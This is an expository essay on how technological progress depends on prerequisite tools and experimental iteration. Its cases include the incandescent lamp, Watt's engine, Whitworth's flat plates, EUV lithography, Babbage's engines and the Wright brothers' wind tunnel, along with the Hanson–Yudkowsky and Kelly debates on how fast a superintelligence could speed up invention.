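# How far technological development depends on prerequisite tools and experimental iteration

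## What it means for one technology to depend on another

A prerequisite of a technology is a tool, material, measurement or piece of knowledge without which nobody can build it. Complex technologies tend to have many prerequisites, most of which have prerequisites of their own, so a new machine usually comes after a long series of earlier ones. It also usually takes a good deal of iteration, in which people build or test something, learn from the result and change the next version. Few people dispute that history has mostly gone this way, but they disagree about why. Physical constraints may make this order unavoidable, or it may reflect how little people can work out in advance, in which case simulation or much better reasoning could shorten the process.

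### The incandescent lamp

An incandescent lamp gives light when an electric current heats a thin conductor, the filament, until it glows. Howell and Schroeder (1927), in *History of the Incandescent Lamp*, date the earliest recorded attempt to 1820, when De la Rue put a coil of platinum wire inside a glass tube. In 1840 William Grove lit a lecture hall with platinum lamps. In 1845 the American J. W. Starr patented a lamp with a carbon rod in the vacuum above a column of mercury, and between 1848 and 1860 the English chemist Joseph Swan tried strips and spirals of carbonized paper. These lamps gave light but were not practical for use in the home.

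Part of the trouble was the filament. Platinum does not burn in air, but it glows brightly enough to be useful only near its melting point. Carbon withstands more heat but burns up in air. Swan's pumps, which used a plunger in a cylinder, left enough air in the glass to help destroy his carbon filaments. In 1865 Herman Sprengel invented a pump in which mercury runs down a long vertical tube, trapping bubbles of air from the vessel above and carrying them out at the bottom. It removed more air than any earlier pump could. William Crookes published an improved way of using the pump in 1875, and his paper prompted Swan to return to the lamp after about fifteen years.

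Thomas Edison began work on the electric light in September 1878, according to the historian Paul Israel, director of the Edison Papers at Rutgers University, and spent most of the following year on platinum lamps. Only a better vacuum made these last longer, as Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* recounts, so his laboratory kept improving its pumps. In October 1879 it tried carbon in the same high vacuum, and a carbonized cotton thread glowed through the night of 21–22 October and into the next day. Israel says it lasted 14½ hours, while the clock times in American Heritage's *1879 let there be light* add up to 13½. Howell and Schroeder say nearly two days, and a popular legend says forty hours, but the laboratory's records contain no evidence of a forty-hour lamp.

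The laboratory then searched for a better filament, moving from thread to bristol board to bamboo. Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023) quotes a biography that puts the number of rejected specimens at more than six thousand, while The Franklin Institute's *Edison's Lightbulb* gives a figure of at least three thousand "theories". Both figures are rough, and they refer to different things.

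A lamp also needs current. Grove got his from a battery, which Howell and Schroeder estimate cost several hundred dollars per kilowatt-hour, compared with about eight cents from the mains in 1927. Michael Faraday built the first dynamo, a machine that turns motion into current, in 1831, but dynamos took about forty more years to become commercially practical. Even then, Edison had to design his own, along with fuses, underground conductors and a meter. His Pearl Street station in New York opened on 4 September 1882 with about 59 customers.

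### Four kinds of dependence

The lamp depended on knowledge, on tools and materials, on iteration and on demand. People who argue about technological progress often shift from one of these kinds of dependence to another.

The clearest case of dependence on knowledge is Edison's lighting system, which relied on an understanding of electrical resistance. Edison wanted customers to switch each lamp on and off separately, as they did with gas, which meant connecting every lamp directly across the supply. His early lamps had a resistance of about 1.1 ohms and took 10 amperes at 11 volts, or 110 watts. A 110-ohm lamp also uses 110 watts, but takes only 1 ampere at 110 volts. The power a wire loses as heat rises with the square of the current, so a wire carrying a tenth of the current can have a hundred times the resistance, and a hundredth of the copper, for the same loss. With low-resistance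 lamps, the copper needed to wire a city would have cost too much. Georg Ohm had found the law behind this reasoning in 1825, but Howell and Schroeder remark that most electricians did not thoroughly understand it in 1879, more than fifty years later.

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is practical skill people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Swan got this kind of knowledge from Charles Stearn, a young bank clerk he found by chance through an advertisement. Stearn knew from his own experiments how to produce a very high vacuum with a mercury pump.

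Needing tools and materials is different from needing knowledge, because people can know exactly what they need and still be unable to make it. Early inventors of incandescent lights knew that a vacuum would help but had no pump good enough to produce one, according to Edison Tech Center's *History of the Incandescent Light*.

A technology can also depend on information gained through repeated trials. When Edison's staff began carbonizing plants, they already had the furnace, the pump and the current, but they didn't know which fibre would last. They found out by testing fibres. Paul Israel counts another year of research between the cotton-thread filament and a commercial lamp. One of the main disputes is whether a better reasoner could have obtained the same information with far fewer trials.

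Demand affects whether anybody tries to develop a technology. By 1877 arc lamps, which produce light from a spark between two carbon rods, had created a market for electric lighting, but they were far too bright for a living room, which left an obvious gap in that market. Crawford (2022) treats demand as a requirement separate from technical possibility, since an invention that nobody will pay for will fail even if somebody makes it. Edison had spent more than $200,000 on research and development by the spring of 1881, and his backers would hardly have put up that much for something they didn't expect to sell.

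### How strong a claim of dependence is

A claim that one technology depends on another can have one of three strengths. For example, "the lamp needed a high vacuum" and "the lamp needed bamboo" differ greatly in strength, even though they are worded the same way.

On the strict reading, one technology depends on another if there is no way to achieve the first without the second. High vacuum comes close to being this kind of prerequisite for carbon-filament lamps. Edison tried filling his bulbs with nitrogen in the early 1880s, and the lamps lasted a twentieth as long as vacuum lamps of equal efficiency. Some thirty years later, General Electric's research laboratory knew far more about hot filaments in gases but still could not make a gas-filled carbon lamp as good as a vacuum one. Repeated failures like these are the kind of evidence history can offer that no other route exists, though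 they don't prove it.

In the economic sense, one technology depends on another if doing without it is possible but far more expensive. Grove, for example, lit an electric lamp without a dynamo, using a battery, but his current cost some thousands of times its later price.

On the accidental reading, the supposed prerequisite just happened to come first. Edison's company sent men to Japan, Brazil and elsewhere for bamboo, used a Japanese variety until 1894, and then replaced it with a better filament made by squirting dissolved cotton through a die. The mercury pump may also have been an accidental prerequisite. Arturo Malignani, who ran a small lighting plant in Udine in northern Italy, had no mercury pumps, and his mechanical pump left about a thousandth of the air in the bulb. He found that phosphorus vapour, released while the filament glowed, removed most of the rest. General Electric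 bought the patent, and the process, introduced in 1896, cut the time needed to pump out a lamp from thirty minutes to about one. A lamp industry without Sprengel's pump is therefore conceivable, although Malignani already knew from other people's lamps that a high vacuum was worth having.

A claim of strict dependence is also easier to defend for a single design than for a function, such as getting light from electricity, that quite different designs can serve. High vacuum may be a strict prerequisite of a good carbon lamp, but incandescent lamps in general do not require it. In 1913 General Electric began selling Irving Langmuir's lamp, in which a coiled tungsten filament glowed in nitrogen at roughly atmospheric pressure. That design had its own prerequisites, including William Coolidge's method, announced in 1910, for drawing brittle tungsten into wire.

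### Working examples and practical products

The date of an invention depends on what counts as having invented it. A historian could date electric lamplight to De la Rue's lamp of 1820, Edison's cotton-thread lamp of 1879 or the Pearl Street station of 1882. Crawford reserves "invention" for something powerful, efficient and reliable enough to solve the whole problem, and counts earlier machines as prototypes. By that standard, the thread lamp of October 1879 was a prototype. Israel writes that Edison himself treated it as the start of a new line of experiments.

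The difference between the two can be large. The thread filament lasted for part of a day. Edison's factory rated its lamps at 600 hours in 1881, and McKenzie (2018), in *Lighting the way*, gives up to 1,200 hours for a bamboo filament. Lamps kept improving long after the first sales. Howell and Schroeder calculate that a 1906 carbon lamp, run at the efficiency of an 1881 lamp, would have lasted 139 times as long.

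The claim that somebody could have built an electric lamp in 1820 is compatible with the claim that nobody could have lit a district of New York with electric lamps before about 1880. The same ambiguity affects statistics on how long inventions lagged behind their prerequisites, since the lag depends on the date chosen.

### The longest chain

Dependencies form a graph: each step points to the steps that need it. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, turned this idea into a method for planning engineering projects, which they developed with the chemical company DuPont. Each step has a duration and a list of steps that must end before it can begin. The rule for computing the schedule is short:

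earliest finish of a step = its own duration + the latest of the earliest finishes among the steps it needs

A step that needs nothing finishes after its own duration. Take four steps, each of which starts as soon as it can:

| Step | Duration | Needs | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | nothing | year 0 | year 2 | none |
| B | 3 years | A | year 2 | year 5 | none |
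| C | 4 years | nothing | year 0 | year 4 | 1 year |
| D | 1 year | B and C | year 5 | year 6 | none |

The work adds up to 10 years, but C can proceed alongside A and B, so the minimum time is 6 years, the length of the longest chain (A, then B, then D). Extra workers can reduce that time only by making one of those three steps faster. Speeding up C doesn't help, because D still has to wait for B until year 5.

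Shortening the longest chain of steps helps only until another chain becomes the longest. If B takes one year instead of three, the project takes five years instead of six. The second year saved on B doesn't shorten the project, because D still can't start until C is finished.

A practical electric lamp depended on both better vacuum pumps and dynamos. If Starr had owned a Sprengel pump in 1845, he could have made a longer-lived lamp, but he would still have had no affordable current to run it.

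Iteration affects the graph through the duration of each step. If the rounds follow one another, a step that consists of trial and error lasts the number of rounds multiplied by the cycle time, which is how long one round of design, building, testing and analysis takes. Edison's threads baked for several hours and cooled for many more, and the lamp of October 1879 then spent nearly eight hours on the pump. Testing adds to the cycle time, and longer-lasting lamps take longer to test. A lamp that lasts 600 hours takes 25 days to burn out. Better guesses about what to try reduce the number of rounds, and testing many lamps side by side gets more out of each round, but neither shortens the 25-day test. Kelley and Walker allow for such minimum times by giving every job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which anyone can do it.

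The method suits building a factory better than it suits invention, because a planner has to list the jobs beforehand, which inventors often cannot do. For research, where the durations are uncertain, Kelley and Walker could not settle on a good measure of how critical a job is, and they called the difficulties "partly philosophical and partly mathematical". Their diagram also leaves out alternatives. In the example, D needs both B and C, whereas a lamp-maker needed either a mercury pump or a substitute, such as phosphorus. Where there are several routes, the minimum time is the longest chain on the quickest route. History records the route people took, which may not have been the quickest.

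### Why the question matters for forecasts

Anyone who predicts what people will be able to build in fifty years, or in the far future, assumes something about this graph, even if they don't say so. Advanced AI makes the assumption matter more, because AI could speed up some steps much more than others. Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could do a team's year of design work in a day. If design is on the longest chain, new technologies arrive sooner, though the gain is limited by the share of the time that was spent on design. If design is like step C, speeding it up doesn't change when they arrive. Forecasters who agree about how intelligent such a system would be can therefore differ by decades about when it could build a given technology. They differ most over molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecular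 machines to build products to atomic precision.

There are four positions in the debate. Some people hold that every technology depends on a tool chain, a series of tools each made or improved with earlier ones, and that insight cannot replace a missing tool. Others emphasize trial and error, arguing that complex designs fail in ways nobody foresees until somebody builds and tests them. A third group thinks that much of the order in which technologies developed reflects the limits of human reasoning, so a much better reasoner, helped by simulation, could skip many of the steps. A fourth group agrees that better reasoning would help, perhaps a great deal, but holds that the time needed to build, measure and wait for results would still limit how fast technology develops.

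## The case that tools must come first

People who put tools first argue that an inventor may understand a machine perfectly and still have to wait until somebody can make its parts, as airplane designers waited for a light engine and physicists who wanted to move single atoms waited for the scanning tunnelling microscope. Roe (1916) writes in *English and American Tool Builders*, "Without machine tools modern machinery could not be built." Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and boring mills, that cut metal to shape. People had to build them with earlier tools, and the same argument applies to those tools in turn. Roe also quotes the engineer William Fairbairn, who thought the dependence was so strict that nobody could have done the mechanical work of his own day thirty years earlier "at any cost".

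### Watt's cylinders

James Watt thought of the separate condenser in the spring of 1765. Earlier steam engines cooled the steam inside the cylinder at every stroke, which wasted much of the heat. Watt meant to cool the steam in a second vessel and keep the cylinder hot. By his own account the invention was complete in his mind within a day or two, but he struggled for ten years to build a full-sized engine that worked.

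Watt's engine needed a closely fitting piston. Older engines could work with a loose one because a layer of water on top sealed the gap, but water would have chilled Watt's cylinder. Nobody around him could satisfactorily bore a cylinder six inches across and two feet long. At the worst place in one 18-inch cylinder, the widest diameter exceeded the narrowest by three-eighths of an inch. Watt packed the piston with cork, oiled rags, old hats and paper, but it still leaked. John Smeaton, one of the leading engineers of the day, saw the engine and reported that "neither the tools nor the workmen existed" to make it precisely enough.

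Smeaton had designed a boring machine himself, for the Carron ironworks in 1769. Its cutting head sat at the end of a long, light bar that had no fixed support there, so the head rested on the inside of the casting and followed its bends and bulges. In 1774 John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who cast and bored cannon at Bersham, near Chester, ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. The cutting head turned with the bar and slid along it, so the bar guided the cut. A crooked casting came out with a straight, round bore if it had enough metal to cut away.

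Wilkinson bored his first cylinder for Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton in 1775. The next year Boulton wrote that a 50-inch cylinder "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part". If the coin was about a millimetre thick, the error was roughly one part in a thousand, compared with one part in 48 for the bad 18-inch cylinder. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* states that the Boulton and Watt engine's success depended entirely on accurate boring.

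Watt's engine is one of the strongest cases for the tools-first position, because he had the idea long before he had the cylinder. Still, the boring mill that made the cylinder contained little that was new. Roe describes oak beams, an iron bar, a toothed rack and a weight on a lever to push the cutters forward, and says that supporting the far end of the bar had simply not occurred to Smeaton or Watt. Somebody who had thought of it in 1765 could probably have built the mill then. Watt lacked the tool for those ten years because nobody had thought of it, which is a weaker kind of barrier than being unable to build it.

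Watt also worked around another missing tool. In the 1780s nobody had a planing machine that could cut the straight metal guides he needed for a piston rod, so he designed a linkage of pivoted rods, called the parallel motion, that kept the piston rod moving in a nearly straight line without guides. Practical planers came about thirty years later.

### How rough tools make finer ones

The simplest form of the tools-first claim is that a tool can only make things less accurate than itself. If that were true, nobody could have made the first accurate tools, but the history of screws and flat plates shows how people did.

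A screw-cutting lathe has a long lead screw that turns in step with the workpiece and pushes the cutting tool along it. Any error in the lead screw reappears in every screw the lathe cuts, so the lathe needs an accurate lead screw before it can cut accurate screws. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* describes how Maudslay, a London toolmaker, made his by spinning cylinders of wood, tin and other soft materials against a crescent-shaped blade set at a carefully measured angle. The slanted edge bit in and forced a steady sideways travel, while another tool cut the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way, and they matched one another remarkably well. They then served as temporary lead screws for cutting permanent ones in harder steel, according to the Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay*.

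Maudslay's lathe of about 1800 could cut many different threads from a single lead screw, because he could change the gear wheels between the screw and the work:

threads per inch on the work = threads per inch on the lead screw × (teeth on the screw's wheel ÷ teeth on the work's wheel)

The lead screw had 30 threads to the inch, and the wheels had from 15 to 50 teeth. With 15 teeth on the work's wheel and 50 on the screw's, the lathe cut 30 × 50 ÷ 15 = 100 threads to the inch. One of the best screws Maudslay made on lathes of this kind was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch and a nut that gripped 600 threads at once. Instrument makers used it to mark out scales for astronomy. Good screws were also useful for measuring, and Maudslay's bench micrometer, which he called "The Lord Chancellor", could show differences of a thousandth of an inch.

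Almost none of the ideas in Maudslay's machine were new. A French book of 1569 shows a lead screw, and a French encyclopedia of 1772 shows a slide-rest, a sliding holder that grips the cutting tool in place of a worker's hand. Maudslay's achievement was to combine them in a machine stiff and accurate enough to be useful. Someone who puts tools first can fairly argue that nobody had built such a machine despite two centuries of drawings.

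Machine tools also depended on flat surfaces, because the sliding parts of a lathe or planer guide the cut. Joseph Whitworth, who joined Maudslay's workshop in 1825, described in an 1840 paper how to make them. In the basic operation, a worker coats one metal plate thinly with colouring matter and rubs another over it. The colour comes off on the second plate's high spots, and the worker removes those with a hand scraper.

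Doing this with two plates does not guarantee that either is flat. If one bulges and the other has a matching hollow, they fit perfectly. A third plate removes the ambiguity. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of the bulge at the centre of each plate, counting a hollow as negative. Two plates fit when their bulges add up to zero, so if every pair fits:

*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0

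From the first two equations, *b* equals *c*. The last one then makes both of them zero, and so *a* is zero too.

Holtzapffel, in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, sets out a workshop routine in which each plate takes a turn as the "arbiter" of the other two. Weinhoffer (2017), in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method*, gives a modern version that rubs the plates together with abrasive. In outline, the procedure goes like this:

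1. File or plane three plates, A, B and C, as flat as the available tools allow.
2. Work A and B against each other until they fit. They may now have opposite curves.
3. Fit C to A, changing only C. B and C now have the same curve.
4. Put B and C together. If both are hollow they touch only at the edges, and if both bulge they rock on the middle. Correct them equally until they fit, which removes most of the shared error.
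5. Fit A to one of them, then repeat the comparisons with the plates in different roles until every pair fits.

*Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* points out that three plates with the same saddle-shaped twist will also fit one another if the worker always matches them the same way round. Giving one plate a quarter-turn exposes the twist.

Whitworth probably did not invent the method. James Nasmyth, who also worked for Maudslay, remembered sets of three plates in daily use in Maudslay's shop and called the method "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". Whitworth made it known and built on it. At the time, according to an obituary in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, a good workman did well to get a shaft right to a thirty-second of an inch. Whitworth's workshop measuring machine combined true planes with a screw of twenty threads to the inch. A wheel with 500 divisions turned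 the screw, and turning it by one division moved the measuring face a ten-thousandth of an inch.

The workers got this accuracy by comparing surfaces and removing the differences, without a flatter plate or a better screw to copy from. The simple form of the claim is therefore false, but a more careful version holds. The workers still needed hard cast iron, scrapers, colouring matter and a great deal of skilled labour. Above all, they needed a test that could reveal errors smaller than those their tools normally left.

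### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips depend on the most elaborate modern tool chain. Lithography projects light through or off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer detail. When the Dutch company ASML began in 1984, the industry used light of 436 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses light of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air both absorb light of that wavelength, so the machine must steer it with mirrors in a vacuum.

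Hiroo Kinoshita, then at the Japanese telephone company NTT, started looking for a way to use extreme ultraviolet light for lithography in the early 1980s. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, no lens or mirror of the time could focus this light for lithography. The solution was a mirror made of many very thin alternating layers. Researchers elsewhere had been developing such mirrors for X-ray microscopes and telescopes, and colleagues of Kinoshita's who studied superconducting films happened to have made one. Kinoshita (2005), *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, dates his first printed pattern to 1985.

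The mirrors then had to be accurate in shape to within a fraction of a nanometre. Kinoshita ordered his from Tinsley, an American firm that also worked on the corrective optics for the Hubble telescope. Its engineers thought they could not achieve that precision without better measurement, and believed that "fabrication is possible if testing is possible." They polished, measured and polished again, much as Whitworth had with colouring matter and a scraper.

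VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, and Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, ASML's own account, carry the story on to the factory. The main enabling technologies were these:

| Technology | What EUV needed | How it developed |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer mirrors | High reflection of very short wavelengths | Close to the theoretical limit in 1985; at most about 70% per mirror |
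| Mirror shaping | Curved surfaces accurate to 0.5 nm or better | About 8 nm around 1990, 1.5 to 1.8 nm in 1993, 0.3 nm in 2000 |
| Mirror measurement | Instruments more accurate than their own optics | A 1990s design used the nearly perfect wave from the end of a glass fibre |
| Light source | 115 watts, by a 2005 estimate | About 10 watts in 2005, eventually 250 |
| Masks | Reflective patterns without defects | Unsolved in the mid-2000s |
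| Photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) | Sharp lines from little light | Unsolved in the mid-2000s |
| Vacuum system | Materials that give off almost no gas | New rules for choosing, handling and cleaning parts |

Imperfect mirrors make the light source harder to build, because it has to make up for the light they lose. If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, six in a row pass about 12% and ten pass about 3%. In the source that ASML finally used, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin every second, striking each one twice to turn it into a plasma that emits light of the right wavelength.

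ASML shipped prototype EUV machines in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production machine in 2013. The first products with chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019, 34 years after Kinoshita's first pattern and 13 years later than the head of ASML's programme had once predicted.

Missing equipment accounted for part of that time. The mirrors, measuring instruments, masks and light source were all equipment problems, and Hofman makes clear that the source held up production long after the optics worked. But there were other causes. Kinoshita's audience in 1986 did not believe his result, and in the same year reviewers for the US government rejected a proposal from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, saying nobody would ever need 0.1-micrometre features on a silicon chip. The US Department of Energy stopped funding its programme in the 1990s, and Intel had to keep the researchers together.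 Chipmakers also kept improving the older deep-ultraviolet method, which made EUV less urgent.

Chips of the so-called 7-nanometre generation can also be made with the older method, deep ultraviolet, so EUV was a prerequisite for them only in the economic sense. By ASML's estimate, quoted in VerWey, such a chip takes 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 with deep ultraviolet. The EUV machine itself depends more strictly on the tools used to make it. It has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and in 1985 a better design on paper would not have supplied a mirror accurate to 0.3 nanometres.

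### Babbage's engines

Charles Babbage's Difference Engine is the usual example of a machine ahead of its tools. Babbage, an English mathematician, set out in the 1820s to build a machine that would calculate and print mathematical tables without human error. It relied on repeated addition, which can produce the values of many formulas. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences grow by 2 each time. A machine can therefore keep listing squares by adding 2 to the last difference and adding the result to the last square.

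The British government paid for the work, and Joseph Clement, who had been chief draftsman to both Bramah and Maudslay, made the parts. Clement stopped work in 1833 with roughly half of the planned 25,000 parts finished, and the government formally gave up in 1842 after spending about £17,000. The popular explanation is that Victorian workshops could not make the parts accurately enough.

The Science Museum in London tested that explanation by building Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler design that Babbage drew in the late 1840s but never tried to build. A team led by curator Doron Swade measured surviving parts from Clement's workshop and found that they matched to about two thousandths of an inch. The team made its own parts no more precisely than Clement could have. The calculating section worked in 1991, and the printer was complete in 2002. A small portion of the original engine, which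 Clement assembled in 1832, also works. In Stockholm, Georg and Edvard Scheutz finished a smaller difference engine in 1853 with far less money than Babbage had received.

So crude parts are a poor explanation. But the museum used modern machines, so we can infer little from its success about what the work would have cost in 1830. Clement had to build special tools to make thousands of nearly identical parts, because nobody yet had a cheap way to make them. Two thousandths of an inch was about fifteen times finer than the thirty-second of an inch that satisfied a good ordinary workman, so Babbage couldn't easily have taken the work elsewhere.

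Bad management made things worse. Babbage wanted to move the work to a building next to his house, and he and Clement fell out over the terms. Clement dismissed the men and kept the special tools, which belonged to him by the custom of the trade. Babbage then became absorbed in a much more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine, and ministers who had already paid for years of work saw little reason to pay for more. The project seems to have lost its funding mostly because of the cost and the quarrel. Of these explanations, only the high cost still supports the tools-first position, and only in its economic sense. Better machine tools would have made the Difference Engine cheaper, and a cheaper engine might have survived bad management.

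Some of the effort spent on the engine still contributed to toolmaking. Whitworth worked in Clement's shop while the engine was being built there, and he based the national standard he proposed in 1841 on Clement's work on screw threads.

### Tools that improve other tools

The economist Robin Hanson described this pattern in general terms in a series of 2008 blog posts, part of an argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other. Chains of aid can loop back. For instance, Wilkinson's mill bored Watt's cylinders, and the first engine that Boulton and Watt built at their Soho works blew air for one of Wilkinson's ironworks.

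Hanson expects progress to be fastest where such loops are short and each tool greatly helps the next. He also thinks these bursts of progress usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Machine tools fit the pattern of a burst fairly well, since Roe places most of the change between about 1800 and 1840, with many refinements but few new principles afterwards.

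Hanson also argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He contrasts this with an imagined company, UberTool, that keeps its improvements to itself and uses each one to make the next until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much.

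Maudslay's workshop supports Hanson's view, since Clement, Whitworth and Nasmyth all learned there and took its methods to their own shops. ASML sells every EUV machine in the world, which looks like the sort of dominance Hanson considers unlikely. But it makes only about 15% of the machine itself and reached its position with help from competitors' customers, national laboratories and thousands of suppliers, so one company can end up with the whole market without having made the progress alone.

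Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had left out how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thought this speed explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he saw no reason for AIs to have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Engelbart's case can't settle the disagreement, partly because his funding ran out and partly because people still had to do the thinking in every cycle of improvement. If software did that thinking, the cycle could run faster, but only in the steps that don't depend on equipment made by others, such as a mirror, mask or boring mill.

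## The case that trial and error cannot be skipped

Engineers can have every tool they need and still not know what to build. People who emphasize trial and error think a much better reasoner would waste fewer trials than humans do but would still need many, because some necessary facts can be learned only through testing.

### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued against it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on the blog The Technium, responding to people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to solve most technical problems almost at once. He predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

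Kelly's main example is medicine. He argues that no intelligence could discover how a cell ages, or how to cure cancer, by reading everything published and thinking about it, because the published work does not contain enough data. He also argues that an AI could not produce working fusion in a day by thinking about all past experiments on nuclear fission, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, since nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

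Kelly (2017) extended the argument to simulation. A model can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. Researchers also have to check the model against reality, and those tests take as long as the real process does.

He concedes that machines smarter than people are probably possible, perhaps before 2045, and has "no doubt" that they would speed up science. He expects them to ask questions no human would ask and to use simulations to help pick out the most promising paths. He ends the 2017 essay by saying that he could be wrong. His argument against instant progress is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would take five years or fifty to find a cancer cure.

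Some of the argument is also too strong. A model's omissions matter only if they affect the answer. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its size and motion, and they don't have to wait for each eclipse before trusting the next prediction. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before physicists detected it, although confirming the prediction required a collider. Kelly's argument is strongest when the missing fact is not in the existing data in any form, but he gives only examples of this and doesn't try to measure how often it happens.

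### Why a design may need testing

An engineer may know which equation governs a wing or a chemical reaction but lack the value of one quantity in it that nobody has measured. If that value can't be calculated from more basic laws, someone has to measure it.

Parts that work separately may fail when combined. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and some faults involve three or more parts. In most pairs, the parts hardly affect each other, but the designer has to know in which pairs they do.

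A model can also leave out what goes wrong. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, gives an example in *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology. In the late 1840s, Robert Stephenson proposed a railway bridge across the Menai Strait in Wales in which trains would run through iron box beams with unsupported spans of 450 feet. His colleagues William Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson tested such beams and found that the main danger was buckling in the thin plates along the top. Engineers had never studied this kind of buckling, and a calculation of the iron's strength alone would have missed it.

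Finally, a technology may need tacit knowledge that a newcomer has to learn in person or rediscover by practice, such as Charles Stearn's skill with mercury pumps.

### The chance of working the first time

A short calculation shows why small doubts about each part add up. Suppose a machine needs all of its *n* parts to work, each untested part works with probability *p*, and the parts fail independently of one another. Then:

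chance that the whole machine works = *p*ⁿ

For a machine with 100 parts, the results are:

| Chance that each part works | Chance that all 100 work |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 99% |

A designer who is right about 99 parts in 100 will therefore usually fail on the first attempt. But the formula does not show that testing is necessary, because a reasoner who could get each part right 999 times in 1,000 would probably succeed the first time. So the dispute is about how accurate reasoning can become without tests.

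Testing parts separately also helps more than the first row of the table suggests. If each of the 100 parts has a 0.9 chance of working, about ten will fail. If the team redesigns those ten and each new version also has a 0.9 chance of working, about one will still fail. The chance that every part works is 37% after two rounds and 90% after three. The team can test the parts at the same time, so the whole process may take only three rounds.

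Both results depend on their assumptions. Testing parts separately doesn't reveal faults that appear only when the parts interact. Parts also don't always fail independently, because a single wrong number can spoil many of them at once, and correcting it may repair them all.

History offers many examples of people who tested a great deal, but they might have needed less testing if they had had better theory and computers. This objection to drawing conclusions from the historical record is much stronger for some technologies than for others.

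### The Wrights' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright designed their early gliders from published data. The standard formula for lift was:

lift = *k* × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The number *k* was Smeaton's coefficient, named after John Smeaton, who had inspected Watt's engine. Engineers took it to be 0.005, with lift in pounds, speed in miles per hour and area in square feet. The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took theirs from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted.

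The brothers concluded from their flights that *k* should be about 0.0033. That correction cuts the predicted lift to 66% of the original figure, but the glider had produced only about 33% of that figure, so half of the corrected lift was still missing. They suspected Lilienthal's tables. To check, they mounted a flat plate and a small model wing on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode through Dayton. If the published data were right, the forces on the plate and the wing would balance and the wheel would stay still, but it turned.

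The brothers then built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long and 16 inches square inside, with a fan that blew air through it at about 25 miles per hour. They cut model wings from thin sheet steel and designed two balances to measure lift and drag. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* puts the number of wings tested at more than 200 in about two months, while NASA puts it between 100 and 200. After these quick trials, they studied a smaller set in detail, changing one feature at a time. NASA gives about 30 models for this set, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* gives 38, and *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* gives about 45.

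The Wright brothers were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. Smeaton's coefficient was wrong, though, and the brothers' wings had a different ratio of length to width from Lilienthal's, and they had not allowed for its effect on lift. They also found Lilienthal's wing curve inefficient and moved its highest point forward to about a quarter of the way back from the front edge. They used the results to design their successful 1902 glider and the propellers of their 1903 airplane.

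The Wrights still learned by trial and error in their wind tunnel, but each trial needed only a strip of steel. The National Park Service writes that the tunnel let them abandon the trial-and-error construction of their first gliders. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* estimates that they might have needed several lifetimes to find a workable design if they had built one full-sized glider a year.

The objection is partly right here. In a letter of September 1901, Wilbur noted that Samuel Langley and the US Weather Bureau had already measured *k* at about 0.0032, so someone who read the existing evidence more carefully could have corrected it without a new experiment. The effect of a wing's proportions could also be calculated, at least in principle. Ludwig Prandtl worked it out during the First World War from the mathematics of airflow, much of which dated from the nineteenth century. Friction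 and the angle at which air stops following the wing and lift collapses were much harder to calculate, so engineers kept measuring them in wind tunnels until computer models replaced some of the tests.

### The search for an ammonia catalyst

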